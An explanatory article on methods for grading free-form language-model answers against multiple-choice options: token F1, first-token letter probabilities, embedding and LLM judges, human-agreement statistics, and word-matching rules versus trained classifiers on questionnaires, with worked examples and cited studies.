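# Scoring free-form language-model answers against multiple-choice options with token F1, embedding similarity and LLM judges

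## The scoring problem and how graders are checked

A language model is a program that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers test a model's knowledge with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. Each item has a question and a short list of possible answers, called options. One option, the key, counts as correct, and the others are distractors. A language model writes a response of a sentence or a page instead of ticking a box, so a human or automatic grader has to turn that response into a mark.

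An invented item will serve as the running example. The question is "What causes the phases of the Moon?" and the options are:

- A: "The Earth's shadow"
- B: "The changing view of its lit half" (the key)
- C: "Clouds on the Moon"
- D: "The Moon's rotation"

A model responds: "It is not the Earth's shadow; we see more or less of the sunlit side."

Most people would quickly mark this response correct. It is harder for software to grade because it spells out option A in full to deny it and conveys option B without using any of its content words. Some automatic graders measure how many words two texts share, usually with token F1. Others convert each text into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the vectors by cosine similarity. The rest use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the response.

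### What the model sees and what the grader compares

Before choosing a grading method, evaluators decide whether the model under test sees the options and whether the grader does. Much of the difficulty of grading depends on these two decisions.

In the traditional set-up, the prompt contains the question and all the options, and the grader matches the response to one of the options. This is mostly a reading task, because the response tends to name a letter or repeat an option's wording. For example, a grader can recover the choice from "B, since the shadow only matters during an eclipse" without knowing any astronomy.

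An evaluator can instead show the options to the grader but not to the model. In this method, called closest-option scoring, the grader assigns the response to the most similar option and gives credit if that option is the key. Because the model never saw the options, its response tends to match them less closely in wording and level of detail, and it may give an answer that none of them covers.

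Another option is to drop the distractors and give the grader only the response and the key, which then serves as a reference answer. With a similarity measure, this becomes threshold scoring, in which the response passes if its similarity to the reference answer exceeds a fixed value. With a language model, it becomes answer matching, in which a second model decides only whether the response means the same as the key. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) advocate this method in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*.

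Chandak and colleagues describe grading a free response as deciding whether it belongs to the question's set of correct answers. Nobody can list that whole set, because it includes every acceptable paraphrase. A multiple-choice item avoids this problem because the model only has to separate one correct answer from a few wrong ones, which can be much easier than producing a correct answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, a four-option test across 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%.

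Withholding the options removes that shortcut, but many items depend on their options to show what kind of answer the question writer wanted. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they kept only those that stand alone and have a single correct answer. Even for the Moon question, which seems clear without its options, "the Moon's orbit around the Earth" is a reasonable answer that does not paraphrase the key. Closest-option scoring could easily match that answer to option D, the Moon's rotation, and a strict answer matcher might well reject it too.

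### Why graders read the text and not the first letter

When the model sees the options, an evaluator can score it without generating any text. Before a model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible first token. The evaluator compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and records the most probable letter as the model's answer. This method takes little compute, and it suited older models that followed instructions too poorly to write a usable answer. Models later trained to follow instructions often open with "Sure" or a refusal, and the Moon response opens with "It". The method still records the most probable of the four letters, even when most of the probability is on other tokens.

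*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model's written answer differs from its most probable first letter. The study gave six models 414 questions on public issues from OpinionQA, a set built from Pew Research Center surveys, and asked each question ten times with the options in a different order. A trained classifier identified the choice in each written answer. The mismatch rate reached 66.2% for the smallest Llama2 chat model (7 billion parameters) and fell to 13.3% for the largest (70 billion). Refusals explained a good part of the mismatch, since the small model refused up to 51.4% of the time, but plenty remained when refusals were excluded. When the instructions included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", the first-letter method picked C for the largest Llama2 model about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. On MMLU,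 the small model's first letter and written answer disagreed on 51.4% of questions, and its accuracy was 41.0% when scored from the text and 34.9% from the first letter.

A follow-up from much the same group, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested four models on MMLU with an explicit request for a single letter. Mismatch still ran from 10.2% for Mistral-7b to 56.8% for Gemma-7b, and Gemma scored 30.2% by first letter against 50.8% by text. They also shuffled the options and measured how much the answers scattered, using entropy, which is zero when the answer never changes. Gemma's entropy was 0.87 by first letter and 0.56 by text. For Mistral, whose first letters mostly matched its text, both came to 0.52. So the first letter does little harm where it agrees with the text, but an evaluator has to read the text to find out whether it does. (The text figures are a little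 loose themselves: the two papers put the same small Llama2 model at 41.0% and 43.1% by text, with an identical 34.9% by first letter.)

Those models are now several generations old, but later checks found the same weakness in newer ones. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the most probable first token is an option letter. On MMLU, it was for 9.5% of questions with Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7% with Phi-4 and 85.9% with Qwen-2-7B. The first token can also be a letter without being the model's answer, as in a response that begins "A possible answer could be C". They propose starting the response for the model with a phrase such as "my answer is:" and reading the next token. This raised the share of valid letters to 99.3% for Llama and 97.0% for Qwen, but only to 41.2% for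 Phi-4. Accuracy measured this way often matched what a classifier got from the full text, with much less computation.

A model can also be forced to output one of the valid options. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting a listed answer to political survey questions, and checked whether each gave the same answer when the layout or order of the options changed. For the largest models, chance-corrected agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text, and 0.74 when it was forced to output a valid option. On three of the four surveys, forcing a valid option predicted real respondents' answers better than free text did.

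*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that when a model reasons at length before answering, a first-token probability does not measure the final answer line the model writes.

The most recent check, *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), applies to graders as well as test-takers. It used a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice item and asks how many of a hundred readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was a letter answering the quoted item instead of a forecast. The five permitted numbers had a median combined probability of around 10⁻¹⁵, but a scorer that reads only those five and rescales their probabilities to sum to one still reports a forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts ranked correct above incorrect readings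 no better than chance. Fixing the opening of the reply improved the ranking modestly. In the evaluation toolkit OpenCompass, 27 of 131 configurations for LLM judges use the same design, quoting a lettered item and then reading the judge's first "A" or "B". For anyone who keeps the first-token method, a minimum check is to add up the probability on the permitted answers before trusting their ranking.

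### Why closest-option scoring needs a "none of these" outcome

Closest-option scoring uses the text of the answer but still forces a choice, because it returns an option for any string. "I can't help with that" has some similarity to each of the four Moon options, and if the most similar happens to be B, the correct option, the refusal is marked correct.

In *Look at the Text*, the small Llama2 model refused all 895 questions in MMLU's section on moral scenarios. If a grader without a "none" outcome spread those refusals evenly over the four options, it would count about 224 of them as correct. Real similarity scores would not spread them evenly, so the actual number could be far higher or lower, and it would depend on the wording of the options rather than on what the model knows.

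Answers that match none of the options are a subtler case. Chandak and colleagues give an example from MMLU-Pro that asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The key is 0. Gemma3-27B computed 2.89 J/K when given only the question. When also given the options, it computed 2.88 J/K, which was not listed, so it chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. That option was also wrong, so the model received no undeserved credit. If 3.2 J/K had been the key to a similar question, the same unlisted result would have earned full credit.

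The classifiers in *Look at the Text* therefore have three labels beyond the four options: "no correct answer", refusal, and "I do not know". Other evaluators use a single category. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) scores a response as incorrect when it contains no valid final answer, for instance because it repeats the list of choices or gives irrelevant explanation. Both policies deny credit, but separate labels let a reader tell ignorance from refusal, and either from a fault in the grader. Grader faults can be large enough to matter. After the grader's makers improved the extraction of Korean answers, the failure rate was below 15% for every model, but failures within that limit could still shift scores by more than many differences between models.

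Threshold scoring allows for a "none" outcome, since a refusal should score below the threshold. But it can also accept a false answer that shares words with the key. "Clouds change our view of its lit half" is false, but it repeats most of the key's words and could score well above the threshold. If the grader also had the distractors, it could at least consider option C as a match for that response.

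### Checking a grader against people

To check a grader, evaluators compare its verdicts on a sample of responses with human verdicts on the same responses. The human verdicts depend on what annotators are asked to judge. Chandak and colleagues' annotators compared responses with the answer key, whereas Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had annotators look up the facts without seeing any reference answer. These standards can give different verdicts. Of the sampled answers that an existing dataset had marked incorrect against its reference lists, they estimate that about 30% were factually correct. Their two annotators also disagreed on 44 of 400 answers, so human verdicts are not always correct.

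Suppose, then, that people and a grader both mark 100 invented responses:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans accept | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Humans reject | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 55 + 25 = 80 responses, or 80%. That sounds better than it is, because a grader that accepted everything would reach 60% here without reading a word. Two common statistics subtract the agreement one would expect by chance. Both have the form

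(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

and they differ in how they compute the expected part. Scott's π pools the two acceptance rates. The average of 60% and 70% is 65%, so expected agreement is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, and π = (0.80 − 0.545) / 0.455 = 0.56. Cohen's κ keeps the rates apart: 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54, and κ = 0.26 / 0.46 = 0.57. The gap is tiny here, but it has a consistent direction. Chandak and colleagues prefer π because, for the same observed agreement, κ goes up as the grader's acceptance rate moves away from the human one, which rewards a grader for being biased.

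Neither number shows what kind of mistake the grader makes, so an evaluator needs two error rates. The strict error is the share of correct responses that the grader rejects, 5/60 or 0.08. The lenient error is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts, 15/40 or 0.38. Their average, the balanced error, is 0.23. Feng and colleagues extend the definitions to graders that award partial credit. Lenient error becomes the average score on incorrect answers, and strict error becomes the average shortfall from full marks on correct ones.

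Unlike the other measures, balanced error doesn't change with the accuracy of the model being graded, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same. If the same grader marks a stronger model that gets 90 of 100 responses right, raw agreement rises to 89% and π drops to 0.46, but balanced error is still 0.23. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which is one minus the balanced error. In their 100,000 simulated cases with three candidate judges each, balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked the tested models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy. They also object that π and κ measure consistency between two raters, when the goal is to measure how well a judge matches the truth. This objection is fair where the human labels are close to the truth, but less clear-cut where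 annotators dispute one answer in nine.

The averaging does hide something: a grader with the two error rates swapped would have the same balanced error and the opposite effect on a benchmark score. In the example the grader reports an accuracy of 70% for a model whose true accuracy, by human verdict, is 60%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation:

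measured accuracy = (1 − strict error) × true accuracy + lenient error × (1 − true accuracy)

With the numbers above, that is 0.917 × 0.60 + 0.375 × 0.40 = 0.70. The direction of the bias depends on the model's true accuracy as well as on the grader. This grader overstates accuracy for models whose true accuracy is below about 82% and understates it for models above that. A model with a true accuracy of 30% would appear to score 54%, and one at 90% would appear to score 86%, so a true gap of 60 points shrinks to about 32.

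Lee and colleagues correct the score by inverting the formula, so that (0.70 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.083 − 0.375) recovers 0.60. The correction needs human labels to estimate the two error rates. In one of their worked cases, narrowing the uncertainty interval to under ten points takes about 200 human-labelled responses, even with unlimited machine-graded ones. The correction also assumes that error rates estimated on one set of responses hold for the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming this when one set of human labels is used for several models, because even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong model first when two are nearly tied.

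## Token F1 and picking the option with the most shared words

The simplest way to match a response to an option is to count the words they share. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) scored multiple-choice questions this way in *UNIFIEDQA*. They trained one model, UnifiedQA, on eight datasets in four formats: copying a phrase from a passage, answering in free wording, choosing from options, and answering yes or no. For multiple choice, the model receives the question and lettered options and replies in words. For example, when the question is what photosynthesis produces that helps plants grow, and the options are water, oxygen, protein and sugar, the expected output is "sugar", with no letter.

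Khashabi and colleagues scored that output by matching it to the closest option by "token overlap" and checking whether that option was the correct answer. The paper does not call the overlap F1 or give a formula for it, but refers readers to the evaluation code. A replication, *Unified Question Answering in Slovene* (2022), is no more specific. It converts both texts to lower case, strips punctuation and takes the "best match".

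The choice of formula probably made little difference to UnifiedQA's scores. The model receives the options as input and has learned to reproduce one of them, and almost any measure of overlap will match an exact copy to the option it came from. The correct answers are also short, averaging 1.5 tokens in CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and 5.0 in the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions.

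The paper also contains an accidental test of what happens when the output matches none of the options. One version of the model, trained only on yes/no questions, scored between 0.0% and 1.7% on five datasets that require a phrase from a passage, as expected if it answers "yes" or "no" to everything. But it scored 14.8% on QASC, which has eight options per question, and 20.8% on CommonsenseQA, which has five. Its outputs presumably shared no words with most of the options, but the scoring rule picked an option anyway, so the scores were close to the 12.5% and 20% expected from random guessing.

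### How token F1 works

The standard measure of word overlap is token F1, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, introduced for a reading test of 107,785 questions on Wikipedia articles. Every answer in SQuAD is a stretch of text from the passage. The paper describes the measure in a few lines, and Naver's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, a copy of the scoring code hosted by the Korean internet company, fills in the details:

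1. Convert both texts to lower case.
2. Delete all punctuation.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the", and any extra spaces.
4. Split each text at the spaces and count the tokens they share.

A token here is always a whole word. Word order plays no part. A repeated word counts only as often as it appears in both texts, as *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) spells out. Precision and recall then follow from the count:

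precision = shared tokens / response length

recall = shared tokens / option length

F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Substituting the two fractions simplifies it to:

F1 = 2 × shared tokens / (response length + option length)

The score is 1 when the two texts contain the same words and 0 when they share none.

Partial credit is useful because people who agree on an answer often mark slightly different stretches of text. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one human answer against the others and got 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. Most mismatches were like "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match gives that pair 0, and token F1 gives it 2 × 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.67.

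Token F1 suits SQuAD unusually well because the model's answer and the reference answer come from the same passage, so a correct answer tends to repeat the reference's words. Each test question also has at least three human answers, and the scorer keeps the highest F1 among them. By contrast, the correct option in a multiple-choice question has only one wording, and a model answering from memory has no passage to copy from.

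The clean-up steps can cause errors when the texts are exam options. The script treats "A" as an article and removes it, so the response "A" becomes an empty string and "Vitamin A" becomes "vitamin". It also deletes punctuation, which turns "3.2" into "32" and "-5" into "5", so a response with a misplaced decimal point or the wrong sign can score a perfect 1.

Papers also clean text differently. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* removes the word "answer" as well, so "Answer: positive" matches "positive" exactly, where the SQuAD script would give 0.67. Because of such differences, Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi (2022) used each dataset's official version of F1 in *UNIFIEDQA-v2*. They also applied SQuAD's F1 to yes/no questions, under which "yes it is correct" scores 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.4 against "yes". The 2020 paper had accepted a longer output if it contained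 the right label and not the wrong one, so the same answer would get full marks. F1 scores are therefore hard to compare across papers unless the papers also state their clean-up rules.

### The Moon question

After these steps, the response to the Moon question reads "it is not earths shadow we see more or less of sunlit side", which is 13 tokens. The four options score as follows:

| Option after clean-up | Tokens | Shared with response | Token F1 |
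|---|---|---|---|
| A: earths shadow | 2 | 2 | 4/15 = 0.27 |
| B: changing view of its lit half (key) | 6 | 1 | 2/19 = 0.11 |
| C: clouds on moon | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D: moons rotation | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Closest-option scoring picks A, which the response explicitly denies, and so marks a correct response wrong. The word "not" has almost no effect because token F1 treats it as one more unmatched word. Without it, the response would have 12 tokens and A would score 4/14 = 0.29. Word-counting rules that sort questionnaire answers have the same problem.

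Token F1 can also give credit to a wrong answer that explicitly rejects the key. The response "It is the Earth's shadow, not the changing view of its lit half" has 11 tokens after clean-up. It scores 4/13 = 0.31 against option A and 12/17 = 0.71 against the key, so it gets full credit.

Option B's one match in the table is the word "of". If the response had been only "we see more or less of the sunlit side", B would have won on that word alone, with an F1 of 2/14 = 0.14, and the mark would have been correct. Without it, all four options would tie at zero, and the mark would depend on how the program breaks ties. Many programs return the first option in the list.

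### What length does to the score

Suppose a response of *m* tokens contains every word of an option that is *k* tokens long. Recall is 1, precision is *k*/*m*, and the score is

F1 = 2*k* / (*m* + *k*)

For a two-word option, this is 1 when the response is just those two words, 0.5 when it has 6 tokens, 0.27 at 13 and 0.04 at 100. An explanation therefore lowers the score of a correct answer even if every word of it is true. Under threshold scoring with a threshold *t*, the response passes only if

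*m* ≤ *k*(2 − *t*) / *t*

With a threshold of 0.5, the response can be at most three times as long as the option. With 0.8, the limit is one and a half times, so a response that contains a two-word option can have only one extra word. These limits cause the most strict errors for models that explain their answers.

Scoring only the final answer removes much of this penalty. *BOS Summary* (2026) still uses token F1 for QuAC, a set of questions asked in conversation. When a model reasons step by step, the study scores only the text after "Answer:" and deletes anything the model writes for the next turn.

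Closest-option scoring handles long responses better because extra words lower every option's score, but they can still change the ranking. In the formula above, F1 rises with *k*, so if a response quotes two options in full, the longer one scores higher, whichever the response endorses. This is why the key won in the example where the response rejected it. If two options share the same number of words with the response, the shorter one scores higher because its length adds less to the denominator. Suppose there were another option besides D, "The Moon's rotation about the Earth", and a model wrote "It is due to the Moon's rotation around our planet". Both options share two tokens with the response, but D scores 4/11 and the other option scores 4/13, although the other option is closer in meaning.

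As the response gets longer, its length dominates the denominator for every option, and the ranking approaches a plain count of shared words. This favours long options, because long responses contain many common words and long options have more of them to match. For example, the wrong answer "In my view it is the Earth's shadow, since the Earth blocks some of its light" has 14 tokens after clean-up. It contains all of option A, which scores 4/16 = 0.25. It also shares "view", "of" and "its" with the key, which scores 6/20 = 0.30 and is picked. Recall alone would have picked A, by 1.0 to 0.5. A paper that reports only "token overlap" leaves out whether it used F1 or recall, and that choice can change the mark for responses like this one.

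### Right answers with no words in common

Token F1 compares spellings, so a correct answer in different words can score zero. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives an example question about which states ruled Silesia, and one of the reference answers is "The early Polish state". A response of "Poland" would share no token with it and score 0. Stemming, which cuts words back to a common root, would not help, because most stemmers give "Poland" and "Polish" different stems. The problem is probably worse in languages with more word endings, such as Slovene, where a noun changes form with its grammatical case.

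The false answer "The early Czech state" shares two of three tokens with the reference and scores 4/6 = 0.67. "Monsoon trough" gets the same score against "movement of the monsoon trough", although both phrases give the same answer, so no threshold can accept the correct answer and reject the false one. Token F1 also ignores word order, so it gives "the Earth orbits the Moon" a perfect score against "the Moon orbits the Earth".

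Saparina and Lapata used token F1 as a reward when training a model to list every reasonable reading of an ambiguous question with an answer to each. They found it fast and effective for training, but less reliable than an LLM judge for the final evaluation. On ambiguous questions about short passages, the standard version of the largest Qwen3 model they tested had a token F1 of 55.2, compared with 47.8 for the version that reasons first. But when an LLM judge measured the share of reference answers each model covered, the reasoning version scored higher, at 66.2% compared with 63.1%.

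Training a small model on the overlap reward raised its overlap score from 44.4 to 72.9 and its judged coverage from 62.3% to 78.1%. The two scales are not equivalent, but some of the larger gain in overlap may come from the model learning to phrase its answers like the references. An evaluator who scores the model with the same overlap measure used to train it can't easily distinguish this change in phrasing from better answers.

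### Replacing an LLM judge with token F1

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, tested replacing part of an LLM judge's work with token F1. They estimate a model's confidence from how well its answers agree. For each question, they sample 16 answers, group the ones that mean the same, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Confidence is exp(−entropy), which equals 1 if all 16 answers fall into one group and 1/16 if each is in its own group.

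Grouping 16 answers can take 120 pairwise comparisons, while judging their correctness takes only 16 checks. Yu and colleagues therefore made a version that uses the LLM judge only for correctness. It counts two answers as equivalent when their token F1 reaches a threshold. They chose the threshold that best reproduced the judge's verdicts on training answers, which was 0.50 for Llama and Mistral and 0.80 for Qwen.

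The study measured the effect with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Suppose the model is right on two questions with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and wrong on two with 0.7 and 0.2. The question it got right has the higher confidence in three of the four right–wrong pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A question counts as right if the judge accepts at least half of the 16 answers.

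The study also trains models to give consistent answers when they are right and scattered ones when they are wrong. The F1 version uses F1 during this training as well. For Llama, the AUROC figures before and after training were:

| Dataset | Untrained, LLM judge | Untrained, token F1 | Trained, LLM judge | Trained, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.705 | 0.668 | 0.913 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.793 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
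| MS MARCO | 0.706 | 0.609 | 0.759 | 0.722 |
| NQ-Open | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.767 | 0.774 |

On HotpotQA, where answers are mostly short names of people, places and things, the trained models lost at most 0.019 across all three model families. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions with free-form sentences as answers, Qwen lost 0.149 and Mistral lost 0.131, leaving them at about 0.65 and 0.60, not far above chance. Yu and colleagues think this is probably because paraphrased sentences share few words, so F1 puts equivalent answers into separate groups.

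The untrained Llama model fits this pattern, with a loss of 0.097 on MS MARCO and at most 0.049 elsewhere, but the trained one doesn't quite, since its largest loss, 0.048, was on TriviaQA. This may be because training with F1 taught Llama to word equivalent answers more alike.

The damage does not show up in calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Averaged over the four datasets, calibration error stayed within 0.01 of its value with the judge for every model family. For the trained Llama model on MS MARCO, it improved from 0.157 to 0.104 while AUROC fell. Splitting equivalent answers into more groups lowers confidence overall, which can bring an overconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy even as that confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are right.

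The study used token F1 to compare answers that the same model gave to the same prompt. The prompt asked for concise answers, so the two texts tended to be similar in length. This was fairly favorable to token F1, since a long response and a three-word option would differ much more. The thresholds came from HotpotQA's short answers. A threshold fitted to sentences might have done somewhat better on MS MARCO, although no threshold would make a paraphrase that scores zero count as a match. The study also compared F1 with an LLM judge, which is a weaker test than a comparison with human labels.

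### When word overlap is enough

Word overlap is good enough when a correct response nearly copies the option. An evaluator can encourage this by showing the model the options, asking for only the text of one option, and scoring only the final answer. Short names are the safest case. Numbers need a clean-up rule that keeps decimal points and minus signs, and letters need a separate rule so that "A" is not removed as an article.

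Token F1 is a poor choice when the model answers without seeing the options, or when it discusses several of them before choosing. It also works poorly when the options share most of their words. If two options are "increases the rate" and "decreases the rate", the response "the rate goes up" scores 0.4 on both.

Because counting words takes very little compute, an evaluator can still use it as a first pass. The program accepts a match when the cleaned response is identical to exactly one option, and sends ties, zeros and partial matches to a grader that can read the sentence. If a model follows the format, few of its responses will need the grader. The Moon response, with scores of 0.27 and 0.11, would count as a partial match, so the program would send it to the grader instead of choosing A.

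## Rule-based matching against trained classifiers on questionnaire answers

Researchers also give language models questionnaires written for people, either to describe the model itself or to simulate human respondents. Questionnaires have no correct answers and every option counts towards the result, so a grader that confuses any two options can change the opinion or trait that researchers attribute to the model. On an exam, confusing two wrong options doesn't affect the score.

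The Regulatory Focus Questionnaire (RFQ) shows how large the change can be. One of its eleven questions asks how often the respondent obeyed their parents' rules, with answers from 1 ("never or seldom") to 5 ("always"). Six questions measure "promotion", the pursuit of gains, and five measure "prevention", the avoidance of losses (Schmalbach, Zenger and colleagues, 2017, *Gain +1 or Avoid −1*). Each score is the mean of the answers to its questions. Seven questions are reverse-scored, so an answer of 1 counts as 5.

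If a grader records a 1 as a 5 on one prevention question, the prevention score moves by 4/5 = 0.8, about one standard deviation (0.79 among the 1,024 people in the study). Even an error of one step moves the score by 0.2, close to the gap between women (3.47) and men (3.24).

Errors in both directions partly cancel out over many responses, but a grader that favours one option can create the appearance of a personality by itself. If it returned 1 for every response, the prevention score would be 4.2 and the promotion score 3.0. If it returned 5 every time, the scores would be 1.8 and 3.0. The promotion score doesn't change because half of the promotion questions are reverse-scored, compared with four of the five prevention questions.

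In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Borin and colleagues (2025) report trait scores of this kind for models. On the Beck Depression Inventory, a clinical questionnaire, Llama 3.1 70B scored as moderately depressed, GPT-4o mini as having a mild mood disturbance, and Qwen 2.5 72B as normal. When they reversed the order of the options, the first two models scored at lower severity levels. The models themselves may well be sensitive to order, but a grader biased toward certain numbers could produce the same pattern.

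### The matching rule

Schelb and colleagues turned responses into answers with a simple word-matching rule. A year later, a group at the same university, Konstanz in Germany, tested a version of it against four trained classifiers. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, describe the rule as follows:

1. Convert the response to lower case, delete punctuation, and split each option into tokens, so that "3. sometimes" becomes "3" and "sometimes".
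2. For each option, calculate the share of its distinct tokens that appear as whole words in the response.
3. Pick the option with the highest share.
4. Return "none" if nothing matches or the top two options tie.

The share in step 2 is essentially recall, so extra words in the response do not lower it. "The best response is 'sometimes 3.'" contains both tokens of option 3 and scores 1. A response that contains both "3. sometimes" and "1. never or seldom" scores 1 on each option, and the tie results in "none".

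Partial matches are riskier. In one example, a model playing a "Ms. Nez" was asked whether she is typically unable to get what she wants out of life. It answered that she gets it "more often than not" and is "rarely, if ever, unable to achieve my goals". A human reader would probably choose "never or seldom". Applied literally, the rule matches one of the three tokens in "5. very often" ("often") and one of the four in "1. never or seldom" ("or"), so it picks 5, the opposite answer. That would lower the promotion score by 4/6 = 0.67.

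The paper's appendix mentions extra heuristics against partial overlaps, which may turn this case into "none". The method there also splits each option into just two parts, the number and the label, which changes some results. For the response "1. sometimes", the word-by-word version picks option 3, with a score of 1/2 against 1/4. With two equal parts, options 1 and 3 tie and the rule returns "none". Anyone reusing the method should check the released code for the exact rule.

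Like token F1, neither version handles negation. On the Moon question, the rule wrongly chooses option A, giving it a perfect 1 and the correct option 2/7, so the scores give no reason to doubt the choice.

### The trained classifiers

The four classifiers use RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters that processes text but does not generate it. Stroligo and colleagues trained it to estimate the probability that a response matches a given option. Each classifier runs once per option and selects the most probable one, so it can handle any number of options.

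Three of the four versions detect "none" through the entropy of the probabilities across the options:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Dividing by log *n*, the maximum for *n* options, gives a value from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 1, when all are equally likely. The classifier returns "none" when this value exceeds a threshold. (The formula printed in the appendix runs the other way, giving 1 to a fully confident classifier, but the thresholds only make sense in the direction described here.)

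The three entropy versions differ in their training data. The original version was trained without "none" responses. The second was trained with them as examples that match no ordinary option. The third was also trained on ordinary responses paired with an option called "none" and marked as mismatches. The fourth classifier does not use entropy and treats "none" as one more option, with both matching and non-matching training examples.

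Entropy is poor at detecting responses that name two options. If the probability splits evenly between two of five options, the normalised entropy is log 2 / log 5 = 0.43. The thresholds for the RFQ were 0.49, 0.54 and 0.81, so all three versions would accept the response and pick one of the two.

Irrelevant responses can also go undetected. Suppose a refusal gets a match probability of 0.02 for one option and 0.001 for each of the other four. If the program rescales these to sum to one, as entropy requires, the first option gets 83% and the entropy is only 0.42. The rescaling hides how unlikely every match was.

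### Results on three sets of responses

Stroligo and colleagues collected responses to the RFQ and to two exams, ARC and a modified MMLU-Pro with two to ten options per question. Five to eight models answered each set, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3 Pro. Human annotators labelled each response with an option or "none". Accuracy in the table is the share of responses on which a classifier agreed with the annotators, whether or not the chosen option was correct.

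| | RFQ | ARC | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | 1,068 | 481 | 498 |
| Share labelled "none" | 10% | 3% | 22% |
| Matching rule | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Classifier with a trained "none" option | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Entropy, original version | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Entropy, second version | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Entropy, third version | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The rule came first on all three sets. Its lead on ARC is about ten responses, too few to mean much, but its leads of six points on the RFQ and nine on MMLU-Pro are more reliable. It also needs no training and sorts each set in under a second, while RoBERTa took between 8 and 16 minutes to train and up to about two minutes to sort each set.

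On the RFQ, most of the rule's advantage came from recognising "none". For six of the eight models, annotators labelled at most 3% of responses "none", and the rule scored 0.97 to 1.00 against 0.94 to 1.00 for the classifier with a trained "none" option. The rule's lead was larger for the other two models. It scored 0.96 against the classifier's 0.70 for the smallest Qwen model, with 30% "none", and 0.81 against 0.71 for Zephyr 7B, with 38%.

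The entropy versions detected no "none" responses on ARC or MMLU-Pro because their thresholds were too high. Stroligo and colleagues tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on the test responses themselves and kept the most accurate. On MMLU-Pro this was 1.0 for all three versions, and since normalised entropy cannot exceed 1.0, no response could be labelled "none". On ARC the thresholds were 1.0, 0.98 and 1.0. Choosing a threshold on the test data usually inflates a method's measured accuracy, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro still could not exceed 78%, because the versions missed every "none" response.

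The thresholds also did not carry over between samples. Schelb and colleagues had chosen 0.359 for the original version using a smaller set of RFQ responses, but the threshold for the larger set was 0.49. An evaluator with a new questionnaire would have no labelled responses to tune on, so the entropy versions would probably do worse in practice than in the table.

### Conditions that favoured the rule

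The models had seen the options, so many responses repeated an option's number or wording. The rule was less accurate on longer responses. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 6 tokens per response on ARC, where the rule made no errors, and 86 on MMLU-Pro, where the rule's accuracy was 0.74. The prompts probably contributed, since the ARC prompt included an instruction to use only the listed options, while the MMLU-Pro prompt contained only the question and options.

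The annotation guidelines also suited a word-matching rule. Annotators labelled a response "none" if it paraphrased an option without giving its number or letter, even if the meaning was clear. Ms. Nez's response got this label. A classifier that understood her paraphrase and chose "never or seldom" would therefore be marked wrong, while a rule that found no matching words would be marked right. Stroligo and colleagues acknowledge that more lenient annotation might favour the trained classifiers. Lenient annotation is arguably better for a personality score, since Ms. Nez did answer the question.

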